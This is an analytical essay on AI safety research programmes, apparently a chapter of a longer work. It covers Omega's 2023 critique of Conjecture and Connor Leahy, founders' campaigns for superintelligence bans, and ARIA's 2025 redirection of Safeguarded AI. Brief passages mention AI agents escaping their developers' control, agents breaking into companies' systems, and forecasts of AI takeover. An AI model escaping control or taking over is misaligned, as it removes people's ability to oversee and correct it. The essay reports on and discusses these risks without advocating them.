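Leahy had no comparable honours. His main credential was the language models he had built with EleutherAI's volunteers. For technology investors in 2022, this was very good evidence that he could gather talented people and get a difficult piece of engineering done. It helped Conjecture raise money from founders and engineers who understood what building such a model involved. But these investors were backing a company that was supposed to earn a profit and did not yet have a plan for cognitive emulation. Leahy's record gave outsiders little reason to accept a scientific claim they couldn't check.

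Dalrymple had earned a degree from MIT at a young age, helped invent a cryptocurrency, held a senior engineering job at Twitter and spent several years working on the idea behind Safeguarded AI. These credentials would attract little press attention, but he needed to convince only one institution, ARIA, which exists to give large budgets to individuals with unusual plans. Safeguarded AI's £59 million was more than twice what LawZero had at its launch, so a founder can raise a lot of money without being famous if an agency is willing to examine the plan closely. The money was tied to his job and stayed at ARIA when he gave the job up.

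Bengio's standing influences a wider range of people. It has helped introduce Scientist AI to philanthropists, reporters and ministers in several countries, most of whom could not have assessed the plan themselves. If he left, LawZero would lose that standing but could keep the money it had brought in. With up to C$300 million promised, LawZero could probably operate for some years before its finances suffered, provided that Canada and Germany have not made their support conditional on his staying. LawZero's announcement mentions no such condition.

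## The public criticism of Conjecture in 2023

Conjecture's first critics mostly wanted to know more about its plan. Omega's *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) went further and questioned whether people should trust the company and Leahy. Two anonymous authors posted it on 12 June on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

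### Two anonymous critics

One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a member of the effective altruism community with no technical background. They were reviewing large safety organisations, starting with the nonprofit Redwood Research. They thought junior researchers often chose employers by how well known they were, because they never heard the criticisms that senior people shared in private.

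The critics believed that signing the post would be professionally unwise. They warned readers that they might be biased or have something to gain, but maintained that their criticisms stood on their own. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the same forum, asked them to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It suggested that a small panel of trusted people could vet anonymous critics. This would have helped because several of the most serious charges came from private conversations, and readers couldn't check them the way they can check an anonymous criticism of a published paper.

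Conjecture saw a draft of the post, and Omega published the company's reply in full. Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, but offered to respond in detail if Omega rewrote it as a set of questions. They also complained that most of it came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and about 15 people who helped to choose its grants. Omega denied this, saying that over 90% of the post was public information or their own opinions. They still removed one conversation about research priorities and some figures on growth plans, and made the tone more neutral.

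### The research and the researchers

Omega considered most of Conjecture's public research low quality. They thought its writers left assumptions unclear, seldom said how confident they were, and sometimes picked only the evidence that suited them. Omega's main examples predated cognitive emulation and included the theory of language models as simulators and a description of a network's internal activity in terms of geometric regions called polytopes. Omega thought both had some merit but offered little evidence.

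The critics said less about cognitive emulation. It seemed extremely difficult to them, and Conjecture had not answered readers who asked for a concrete research path. They suggested that Conjecture could show the details to a few trusted researchers if publishing them was too dangerous.

Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It objected that the post criticised outdated strategies and ignored the current one, but Conjecture was withholding most of the information a critic would have needed.

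Readers could easily settle at least one of the disputes by checking the simulators post. Omega reported that the post ended by suggesting that an AI playing a superintelligent character would itself be superintelligent. A LessWrong commenter replied that the post did not end that way or make the claim anywhere.

A commenter with no stake in Conjecture raised a more general objection. Some research groups try many ideas quickly in the hope that one will prove very important, and most of their early results will disappoint. He argued that outsiders should judge such a group by how it looks for ideas and responds to failure. Conjecture had responded to its slow start by working in sprints of about two weeks. He admitted that the results were not very impressive so far, but said he knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of them.

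Omega answered that the failures also cost money, and that $10 million and a team of 20 was a lot to spend on speculation. Another commenter added that a group can't claim funding just by calling its research exploratory, so its defenders should explain why they expect it to succeed. This reply is fair, but later developments partly support the objection. Some of the work that had impressed those independent researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool for studying language models. This lends little support to cognitive emulation, however, because Lee Sharkey, the lead author of Conjecture's post on sparse autoencoders, was among the researchers who left after the company adopted its new plan.

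Omega also criticised the leadership's research record. Leahy had an undergraduate degree in computer science and two years of professional experience in machine learning. Omega contrasted Conjecture's leaders with Paul Christiano, who had produced several well-known ideas and methods before he founded the Alignment Research Center. They added this comparison to the post after the debate had begun.

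Some readers thought Omega was complaining that Leahy was not a professor. One, who worked in soil science, wrote that his own boss was not an academic and didn't need to be, because the boss's job was to find money and deal with outsiders. Omega replied that they had meant that the team had no senior technical expert, and that they had not commented on Leahy's leadership skills. A commenter then named Beren Millidge as such an expert, but learned that he had reportedly just left.

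The denial about leadership skills is narrower than it sounds. Omega had not called Leahy a poor manager, but had written that he and his co-founders had little experience of expanding a research organisation and reacted defensively to criticism, both of which most people would count as part of leadership.

### Allegations about Leahy's character

Omega wrote that they were concerned about Leahy's character and trustworthiness. They also credited him with building a company in his early twenties, speaking publicly about AI safety and changing his mind in response to arguments. Their most serious allegation was that he and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to investors and officials. Their other allegations concerned events with a public record.

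In June 2019 Leahy, then a student, claimed to have reproduced GPT-2. According to Omega, his model was weaker than even OpenAI's smallest version. Omega compared their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Leahy had reported 43.79 for his model, against 29.41 for OpenAI's smallest version and 18.34 for its largest. He later explained that his evaluation code was faulty, that he had let training and test data mix, and that his sample texts came from a model only halfway through training. Omega saw a lack of care about accuracy, but called the project a substantial achievement for an undergraduate. Conjecture objected that Omega was using mistakes Leahy had openly admitted as evidence of low integrity.

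Omega also alleged that Leahy had intensified the race to build powerful AI. By their account, Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, from EleutherAI's chat server. Several safety researchers had warned Leahy privately that an open collective would be hard to control. Conjecture replied that the race came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building superintelligence by choice. Omega agreed that Conjecture's contribution was far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Even if Omega's account is right, Leahy could have helped a competitor without meaning to, so the account is better evidence about his foresight than about his honesty.

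Finally, Omega criticised Leahy for changing his position on releasing language models. In 2019 he planned to publish his full copy of GPT-2, but others persuaded him to wait, and he released it a week after OpenAI released the original. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment research. In July 2022 he shared Conjecture's secrecy policy, which Omega considered among the strictest at any AI company.

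One commenter thought it unfair to hold this against Leahy, since people will stop changing their minds in public if others treat it as a character flaw. Omega answered that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other with little new evidence and little public explanation. Omega also concluded that outsiders should regard the secrecy policy as a short-term stance because it had no legal force. The commenter's objection is a good defence of Leahy's character, but it doesn't affect this conclusion, because even an honest man could cancel the policy on his own once he stopped agreeing with it.

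The same policy gave Leahy access to every secret project, while other employees might not know that some of them existed. Omega worried that staff therefore couldn't judge whether the company's work as a whole was making AI more dangerous.

### Growth, investors and officials

Conjecture had grown from four people in late 2021 to at least 22. Omega argued that a research group should stay small until it has found a promising direction, because a larger one needs more management and its members start to defend their pet projects. They advised the company to stop hiring junior staff. Conjecture replied only that its strategy was debatable and had changed before. One LessWrong commenter thought the growth made sense for a company that wanted to stay slightly behind the state of the art, since this takes many engineers, and another wanted Conjecture to have even more staff. Omega had also warned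 that growth would make changing direction harder. The company had just changed direction, though many of the researchers who studied the inner workings of models left as a result.

As far as Omega knew, Conjecture's founders held most of the voting shares and investors owned about a third of the company. Omega feared that investors with little interest in alignment would press for profits, and that Conjecture might start training larger language models to compete if its products disappointed. Conjecture's first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, seemed to Omega no more powerful than free software.

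They also alleged that Leahy told investors and safety funders different stories. An experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, even though its main focus was safety. In later comments, Omega mentioned several other sources who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Omega named none of these people.

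The commenter who had defended exploratory research asked whether Omega had spoken to the investors. Current and former employees had given him the impression that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that every investor knew what they were paying for. Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume that investors want profit. He wrote that the two accounts conflicted, but that he saw no strong reason to think Omega's was the wrong one. Omega then clarified that they were claiming only that Leahy's pitch gave the impression that Conjecture was primarily developing products, not that he hid the alignment work from investors.

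That is a much weaker charge. Conjecture had announced in 2022 that it would sell products and do alignment research, so an honest founder might well talk mostly about products to investors and mostly about safety to donors. It would be dishonest if this misled either group about how the company would spend its money. Pitch documents or statements from investors could show whether this happened, but neither side produced any. A third commenter, who had considered writing his own critical post, also listed honesty as a concern. He may have heard it from the same people as Omega, so his comment may not be independent evidence.

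Omega offered even less evidence about Conjecture's dealings with government. They had heard that the company overstated its standing among safety researchers when talking to officials, and that its outreach was losing goodwill. Their sources had asked for confidentiality, and Omega acknowledged that this made it difficult for Conjecture to respond. When a commenter asked what they meant, Omega said they judged expertise mainly by the quality of research, and standing by their conversations with senior researchers.

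A safety researcher at the academic centre CHAI thought this was the wrong test for someone who advises governments, and that such a person should have thought deeply about the problem and know the range of opinion in the field. He thought Leahy did fairly well by that measure, and considered closer to ten people than a hundred more expert. Conjecture suspected that it was really being accused because it had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic. Omega denied this and said they shared some of Conjecture's concerns about that support.

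### The advice to job-seekers

The original *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* said that Omega "would advise against working at Conjecture". The defender of exploratory research objected that such advice needed very strong evidence, because inexperienced job-seekers would take it seriously. Another commenter asked why a public warning should need more evidence than a public recommendation, since employers already have an incentive to advertise their strengths and few people gain by pointing out their faults. This argument persuaded the defender, who stopped calling the advice unjustified and said only that Omega should have worded it differently.

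People with direct experience of the company disagreed about it. An employee reported that six out of six colleagues enjoyed working there, and someone who had recently left recommended it. The commenter who had considered writing his own critique had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or thought about working there, and none was positive. The positive and negative accounts could both be accurate, because unhappy employees tend to leave and those who stay may not want to complain to a colleague.

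By 16 June, Omega had changed the recommendation to say that they would generally recommend most other safety organisations above Conjecture. They added that Conjecture might be the best choice for a few people who were excited by cognitive emulation, could work with little mentoring, and could resist any pressure to make AI more capable. They also withdrew a suggestion that most research jobs at prominent AI companies offered better mentoring, and pointed instead to doctoral study and applied teams at technology firms.

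Omega kept their other recommendations. They still thought that nobody should give Conjecture more money until it had dealt with their main concerns, and that safety organisations should consider how much legitimacy to lend it. They added an example of the stronger governance they had in mind, in which voting control would pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value.

### When a leader's conduct bears on a plan

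Rejecting the technical argument for cognitive emulation because Leahy mismeasured a model when he was a student would be an ad hominem fallacy, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Omega mostly avoided this. They doubted the plan because it looked hard and its details were secret. They used the evidence about Leahy to advise people on whether to work for Conjecture, fund it or endorse it, decisions that depend on more than whether the argument is sound.

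A leader's conduct matters more when outsiders have to take the leader's word. An announcement by Conjecture that a private test had succeeded would be weak evidence if the company's leader often mistook failures for successes. Bengio's confidence in Scientist AI is likewise weak evidence if he would readily believe in a method that fails.

If the company instead published the system and anyone could repeat the test, the leader's habits would soon matter very little. For example, Leahy wrongly claimed to have reproduced GPT-2 in a student project, but he had published a figure that anyone could compare with OpenAI's, so nobody had to decide whether he was trustworthy.

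Secrecy therefore made cognitive emulation depend more on Leahy's reputation than it needed to. Conjecture may have had good reasons for withholding its methods, but outsiders then had to trust its leaders on matters they could otherwise have checked. Omega proposed showing the details to a few independent researchers, which would have reduced this problem without making the methods public.

Nobody can check in advance whether a company will keep a promise not to advance dangerous capabilities. Even if it intends to, it may have to choose three years later between breaking the promise and running out of money. Its past conduct and the pressure from its investors are therefore both relevant. Leahy's changes of position show that his opinion of what is safe to release can change, and that Conjecture's policy could change with it, but they don't show that he would break his word.

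Omega's proposal for an independent board is more useful here than their allegations about Leahy's character. Even people who thought him entirely honest could want a rule he could not cancel alone. Such a rule could also remain in force after he left, whereas a successor might not feel bound by a promise that rested on Leahy's reputation.

Leadership also affects whether a company can carry out a sound plan. Cognitive emulation needed years of skilled engineering, so high staff turnover or a shortage of senior researchers would be good reasons to doubt that Conjecture would finish it, but not to expect another team to fail.

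### What the post changed

When a reader compared the post's scores on two forums, it had 154 from 136 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum but only 24 from 105 votes on LessWrong. To explain the gap, some commenters suggested that LessWrong's readers were closer to Conjecture in culture or shared more of its pessimism about AI. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, Omega admitted that they had expected less criticism and had failed to explain why they were writing the series. They planned to review Anthropic next, but a reader later regretted that they had not continued.

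Any effect on Conjecture itself is harder to find. Its staff shrank slightly between 2023 and 2024, but growth had slowed before the post appeared, and many researchers had left over the change of plan. According to Omega, the company's attempt to raise money from investors sympathetic to effective altruism had largely failed before the post was published, so the post did not cause that failure. The post may have discouraged later donors or applicants, but nobody in the published discussions reported turning down a job or withholding a grant because of it. One reader considering a full-time move into AI safety welcomed the series as help with judging employers, but wrote that this instalment had not meaningfully changed his opinion of Conjecture.

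The post probably did little to change opinions of cognitive emulation either, since readers had already made its main complaint in February. There is no sign that Omega's criticism prompted the more detailed roadmap of 2024.

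## Founders who run technical programmes and campaign on AI policy

Leahy's dealings with officials, which Omega criticised in 2023, became a larger part of his work in the following years. Bengio has also pressed governments to act, and Dalrymple did so more cautiously. All three asked for restraint on powerful AI while running programmes meant to make such AI safe. Such campaigning may give slow research the time it needs, but it may also damage the trust in a founder that the research depends on.

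### Leahy's campaigns and his post at ControlAI

In March 2023, a month after Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, Leahy and Bengio both signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading ones did.

Leahy thought regulation was the most likely way to gain time. He preferred a legal cap on the computing power used to train a model, because it was simple to understand and enforce. He admitted that a cap might not stop progress from better software. He was also impatient with people who wanted a pause but wouldn't say so. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour described an argument they kept hearing from researchers, investors and politicians: a halt would be ideal but is infeasible,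 and asking for one would look extreme, so it is better to ask for something modest.

In late 2024 Leahy published *The Compendium* with Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. In more than 100 pages, it explains to non-technical readers why its authors expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. It also argues that existing safety research is far too small for the problem and urges readers to take political action.

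Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Accounts of Leahy's role there differ, but the group's own pages resolve most of the differences. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as founder and chief executive, and one version of the page names nine staff but not Leahy. The ControlAI Podcast's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* introduced Miotti as ControlAI's director and Leahy as Conjecture's chief executive. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* now lists him as the group's US Executive Director, a post he took when he left Conjecture in 2026. He had advised the group before that, but he did not found it and does not run all of it.

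ControlAI and Conjecture were nevertheless close. Leahy called ControlAI a "sister org" in 2024, and Shimi, who had once run a training programme for new researchers at Conjecture, became a policy researcher at ControlAI. Their legal separation still mattered because ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits US law places on charities. It also has no investors expecting a return, while Conjecture had both investors and products to sell.

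ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that since November 2024 the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, and that over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign. These are the group's own figures, and supporting a campaign commits a politician to much less than voting for a law.

### The bills to ban superintelligence

The campaign reached two legislatures in September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would prohibit superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and commit the government to seeking an international agreement. On 8 September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same main aims.

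In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the United States to seek agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

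Leahy's part in this bill is hard to establish. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had spent months sharing its own draft with congressional offices of both parties. The sponsors' announcement mentions neither ControlAI nor Leahy, and its main evidence is a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. The proposals also differ, since ControlAI's draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would temporarily halt all advanced development.

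Sanders and ControlAI disagreed more openly about data centres. In March 2026 Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop new construction until Congress passed safeguards. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, opposed such a ban in only one country. They argued that superintelligence would still be developed elsewhere and the United States would have disarmed alone.

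The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, though Scholz stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

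### Bengio and Dalrymple

Bengio's policy requests have become more drastic. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked for regulation that could adapt quickly, international coordination, and much more research on safety and on defences against AI that escapes control. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

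By November 2026 he wanted companies to stop developing more capable systems. He told CBS News that this was most urgent for the computing power used to train the next generation of models. Most computing power, he said, now goes into training future systems instead of using existing ones for society's benefit. He left open how governments should slow the companies down, and said that serious discussion of the details would begin only once people understood the danger. He also asked employees of the AI companies, including those who work on safety, to reconsider their jobs.

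Dalrymple's best-known intervention was an interview with The Guardian in January 2026, while he was still Programme Director at ARIA. DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) summarises his forecast that by late 2026 AI could do a full day's research and development work unaided. He feared that commercial pressure would put such systems into use before anyone could show they were reliable. He advised governments not to assume that advanced models would be dependable, and asked for monitoring and restrictions in the meantime. He did not campaign for a particular law, which would have been awkward for someone spending public money at a government agency.

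He also warned in the interview that strong guarantees of reliability, the kind Safeguarded AI existed to produce, might arrive too late to depend on.

### What campaigning can do for research

All three plans are slow, which is the best reason for their founders to campaign. Suppose a safe design needs six years of work, and campaigning would add a seventh. If rivals will build something dangerous in five years, the design will be late whether or not the founder campaigns. It can succeed only if somebody delays the rivals, so a founder who can help do that is right to try. But if the rivals need six and a half years, the design would be ready first without the campaign, and the extra year makes it late unless the campaign delays them enough. This is why someone as pessimistic about timing as Leahy would leave research for politics sooner than someone who expects to finish in time.

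Campaigning also brings attention, some of which turns into money. A minister who has heard for months that AI agents are breaking into other companies' systems has a reason to ask who is building an alternative, and Bengio can discuss both the risk and the alternative. But donors can also decide that only a ban will work and give their money to the people campaigning for one. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI asks for more each year than LawZero had raised in total by April 2026.

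The first drawback of campaigning is that it takes up the founder's time. Each week he spends on television will set back a programme that relies on him to settle technical disputes, but may have little effect on one with strong deputies.

A founder who campaigns can also lose a reputation for neutrality, and so can an institution associated with them. DigiconAsia began its account of Dalrymple's interview by attributing the warning to ARIA, although the forecasts were Dalrymple's. The risk is greater for Bengio because he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is useful only if governments with very different policies accept its account of the evidence. Readers who know that its chair wants the companies to stop may suspect that the report is biased towards that view, even if it isn't.

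A founder who warns of a danger and offers the remedy profits from being believed, which raises the suspicion that the alarm is a way to sell the product. One test is how the founder's preferred policy would affect the founder's own programme. A ban on superintelligence would have helped Conjecture commercially by removing the most capable competitors to its bounded software. Leahy has kept campaigning since he left and no longer had that software to sell, so selling it can't have been his main motive, although he now earns his living from the campaign. Limits on computing power could one day prevent LawZero from training Scientist AI at full scale, so Bengio is asking for a rule that might hurt him. Dalrymple publicly cast doubt on his own product, which people who exaggerate a danger to sell something rarely do.

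### If a safe design is possible, why ban the goal?

Leahy and Bengio have both said that people could build powerful AI safely, but they also want governments to forbid the most powerful AI. Critics can argue that these positions conflict, since designs that work would seem to make the ban unnecessary, and there seems to be no point in developing them if only a ban can prevent the danger.

Leahy replied to this in 2026 in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He supposes that some research plan would, if completed, produce a superintelligence that people can control. He argues that an uncontrolled one is far easier to build and lies on the same technical path, so the researchers, or anyone who has followed their work, will be able to build it before the plan is complete. Somebody will then do so unless something stops everyone. Even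 people who want the safe version therefore need a worldwide ban first.

The argument depends on how much harder the safe version is to build, which differs across the three programmes. Leahy's premise describes his own slow route well. It also fits Dalrymple's original design, since anyone able to build the whole gatekeeper could build its untrusted AI and leave out the checks. Bengio disputes the premise because he thinks Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model. If he is right, the dangerous part of development would be short, but companies would still have to choose his method, and none of the leading ones has.

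A reader of *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. The reader imagined a textbook on building safe superintelligence, with instructions simple enough to follow. Most people would then build the safe kind, because few want to cause a catastrophe. On this view, a ban and safety research need each other, because the ban provides time to write the textbook and current research contributes to it.

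Bengio argues that AI would need political control even after the technical problem is solved. He told CBS News that people would still have to be prevented from using very powerful AI against one another for wealth, power or hatred, and he doubted that society was ready. A Scientist AI that answered every question honestly would also answer a dictator's questions. Leahy likewise said that solving alignment would make disaster less likely, but that every good future he could imagine still included a dangerous period of human misuse.

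Leahy also objects to building superintelligence without public consent, and better engineering could not remove this objection. He compares doing so to exposing your neighbours to a risk of death because you believe you are a good person. He would see the matter differently if the majority had voted to accept the risk. This is stricter than his position in 2022, when he wrote that an aligned and understandable AI in almost anybody's hands would be a tremendous win, and promised to keep control of Conjecture himself. Wanting a ban on superintelligence is still consistent with building bounded software, since the software was never supposed to be superintelligent.

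Whether Bengio is consistent depends on how a ban is worded. In 2025 he signed a call for a conditional ban, and research on Scientist AI could help to meet its first condition, that scientists agree superintelligence can be built safely. The American bill has no such condition. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition concerns ability and does not mention goals, so the bill would permanently ban a full-scale Scientist AI.

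Miotti uses "superintelligence" differently, to mean swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. Under that definition, a controllable system is not superintelligence, so a ban would leave Bengio free to continue. Whether a founder's research contradicts his politics therefore depends on which kind of system he wants to ban. A ban that kept the strongest systems from being built could even make Bengio's first product, a guardrail, easier to build, because the guardrail would need to match only weaker systems.

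### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists who campaign lose credibility. They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. The mildest post reported a finding about carbon dioxide. Three others described the risks of climate change, weighed the arguments for and against various responses, or urged people to act without naming a policy. The last two backed specific policies, one to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations and the other to build more nuclear power stations.

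Readers found Wilson about equally credible after five of the posts, and less credible only after he called for more nuclear power. None of the posts made a significant difference to readers' trust in climate scientists as a group. Advocacy in itself therefore did him little harm, and even calling for a specific policy did not always hurt his credibility. Kotcher's team could not tell why the nuclear post lowered it. Readers may have disliked nuclear power or been surprised that a climate scientist proposed it.

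Floyd Jiuyun Zhang found a much larger penalty in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023). The journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 supporters of Biden and Donald Trump, and showed half of them a message about the endorsement and the other half a message about the journal's visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature far less. Reading about it also cut their requests for Nature's Covid-19 articles by more than a third and slightly lowered their trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters barely changed their views of the journal, and the endorsement had almost no effect on what either side thought of the candidates.

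Together the experiments suggest that the public forgives a scientist for taking a position much more readily than it forgives a scientific institution for siding with a political party. It therefore matters who sponsors an AI bill. Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. If voters come to see a ban on superintelligence as a progressive cause, its scientific supporters could lose conservatives' trust, as Nature did. ControlAI seems aware of this risk. It has approached both parties, and Miotti points out that the signatories of the October 2025 statement ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

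The results apply only partly to Bengio and Leahy. Wilson was a stranger who published one post, whereas they have repeated their warnings for years to people who already have an opinion of them. Wilson also had no laboratory to fund or product to sell, so readers had no reason to suspect him of profiting from their alarm. Both experiments measured the opinions of ordinary Americans, but a programme depends more on a few dozen donors, officials and possible recruits, who know much more about the founder and may react differently. A researcher considering a job at LawZero might respect Bengio more for speaking out, while a researcher at a leading AI company might respect him less after he has asked them to reconsider working there.

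### Two other ways to combine research and politics

Paul Christiano campaigns far less than Leahy or Bengio, though he is at least as alarmed. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical method of alignment to fall back on if today's methods fail. In November 2026, after publishing little for the public in recent years, he gave three lectures in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, and put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security and institutions to stop when it matters most.

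He called for restraint as an individual, so the Alignment Research Center does not have to promote that view, and the charity that published the lectures had no stake in his research. But he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he helps oversee one of the companies that would have to slow down. Some listeners will think this makes him better informed, and others will think it compromises him. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and his research centre kept working without him in charge. This suggests that a founder can spend years on public policy without ending a programme if others can direct the research.

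The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley went further and put politics ahead of its research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it worked on the mathematics of aligning superintelligence. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come first. MIRI's leaders no longer believed that alignment research, including their own, could succeed in time without an international agreement to halt AI progress. *The Problem*, MIRI's later statement of its case, argues that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought the argument to a wide readership in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

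Critics could accuse MIRI of giving up, but hardly of inconsistency, because it no longer offers a design that would make its warnings unnecessary. Its new work also needs different people. A mathematician who joined to study how an ideal reasoner should make decisions is not obviously suited to briefing a congressional office, and several of MIRI's researchers left to continue their work elsewhere. Leahy reached much the same conclusion about timing as Bourgon, but he moved to an organisation that already campaigned full-time rather than trying to turn Conjecture into one.

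## Who can change a programme's direction

MIRI could put politics ahead of mathematics because its leaders had the authority to order the change. Authority works differently in each of the three programmes. Conjecture was a company, so its directors made the decisions and the holders of its voting shares could replace them. ARIA spends public money under a written agreement with a government department. LawZero is a nonprofit with a board but no owners. The founder's judgement played a large part in every major change so far, so it matters who had the power to refuse those changes.

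### The rules at ARIA

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors ARIA but does not choose its research. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA decides which programmes to run, and people with technical expertise decide which projects get money. The chief executive answers to Parliament for the spending and should follow the board's directions except in very exceptional circumstances. ARIA has to report its progress to the department and try to warn it before any announcement involving significant programme funding, but does not need its consent to change a research plan. The agreement was due for review by January 2026, so these rules presumably still applied when Dalrymple changed course in 2025.

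Programme Directors have a great deal of freedom within this arrangement. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* describes them as setting research teams' goals, redirecting the teams' efforts and cutting projects that aren't working. They usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, so a director who waits a year for better evidence may lose a third of their time.

### The November 2025 decision

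In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for a single £18 million grant to run the programme's machine-learning work from a new or affiliated British nonprofit. Applications were due on 1 October, and the successful team was to start at the beginning of 2026.

In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled that shortly before the deadline he told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered abandoning the process so late, but he quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who said, "Great, let's do it." The deadline suggests that the conversation took place around the end of September.

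Dalrymple made the forecast, but Rowstron had the idea of acting on it immediately, and Gur could have said no. Dalrymple didn't mention anyone who argued for continuing, or any board vote.

His reason was the progress of frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading companies. Every frontier model released in the previous 12 months had been better than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations, and he stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models. He had planned the machine-learning area to develop abilities that AI systems lacked, but he now expected many of those abilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

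ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple had intended the tools mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but now also wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a barrier against unwanted network traffic that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. It would protect the point-to-point connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the open internet. AI was giving more people the means to attack these connections.

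The firewall had a precedent in HACMS, an American defence research programme that had built formally verified software. That software withstood sustained attempts to break into real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to succeed Gur at ARIA. Dalrymple also expected results sooner from software than from physical infrastructure, which mattered to him because he thought AI would change society earlier than he had once assumed. He called the firewall a hypothesis, and by May 2026 ARIA had widened the aim to cybersecurity in general.

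The decision also meant that the programme would partly depend on ordinary AI development, to which it had set out to build an alternative. The cancelled nonprofit would have worked in a secure facility and guarded its methods. Dalrymple now proposed to release the tools openly so that the leading AI companies could train their next models to write proofs, and he hoped that better models would make the tools more useful.

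### The teams that had been applying

ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and others could also apply in the final round. Applications were 30 to 50 pages long. They had to show that other funders had conditionally promised at least £3.6 million, a fifth of the grant, and ideally that outstanding researchers had agreed to join. A serious applicant would have done most of this by late September, so stopping then saved the teams little more than a few weeks of waiting. In its accounts of the decision, ARIA doesn't say how many teams had applied or whether it offered them anything beyond the money for preparation.

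The rest of the programme had to change too. Under the old timetable, the nonprofit would have approved the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in late summer 2027. ARIA's revised thesis lists maintenance after the programme ends among its open questions.

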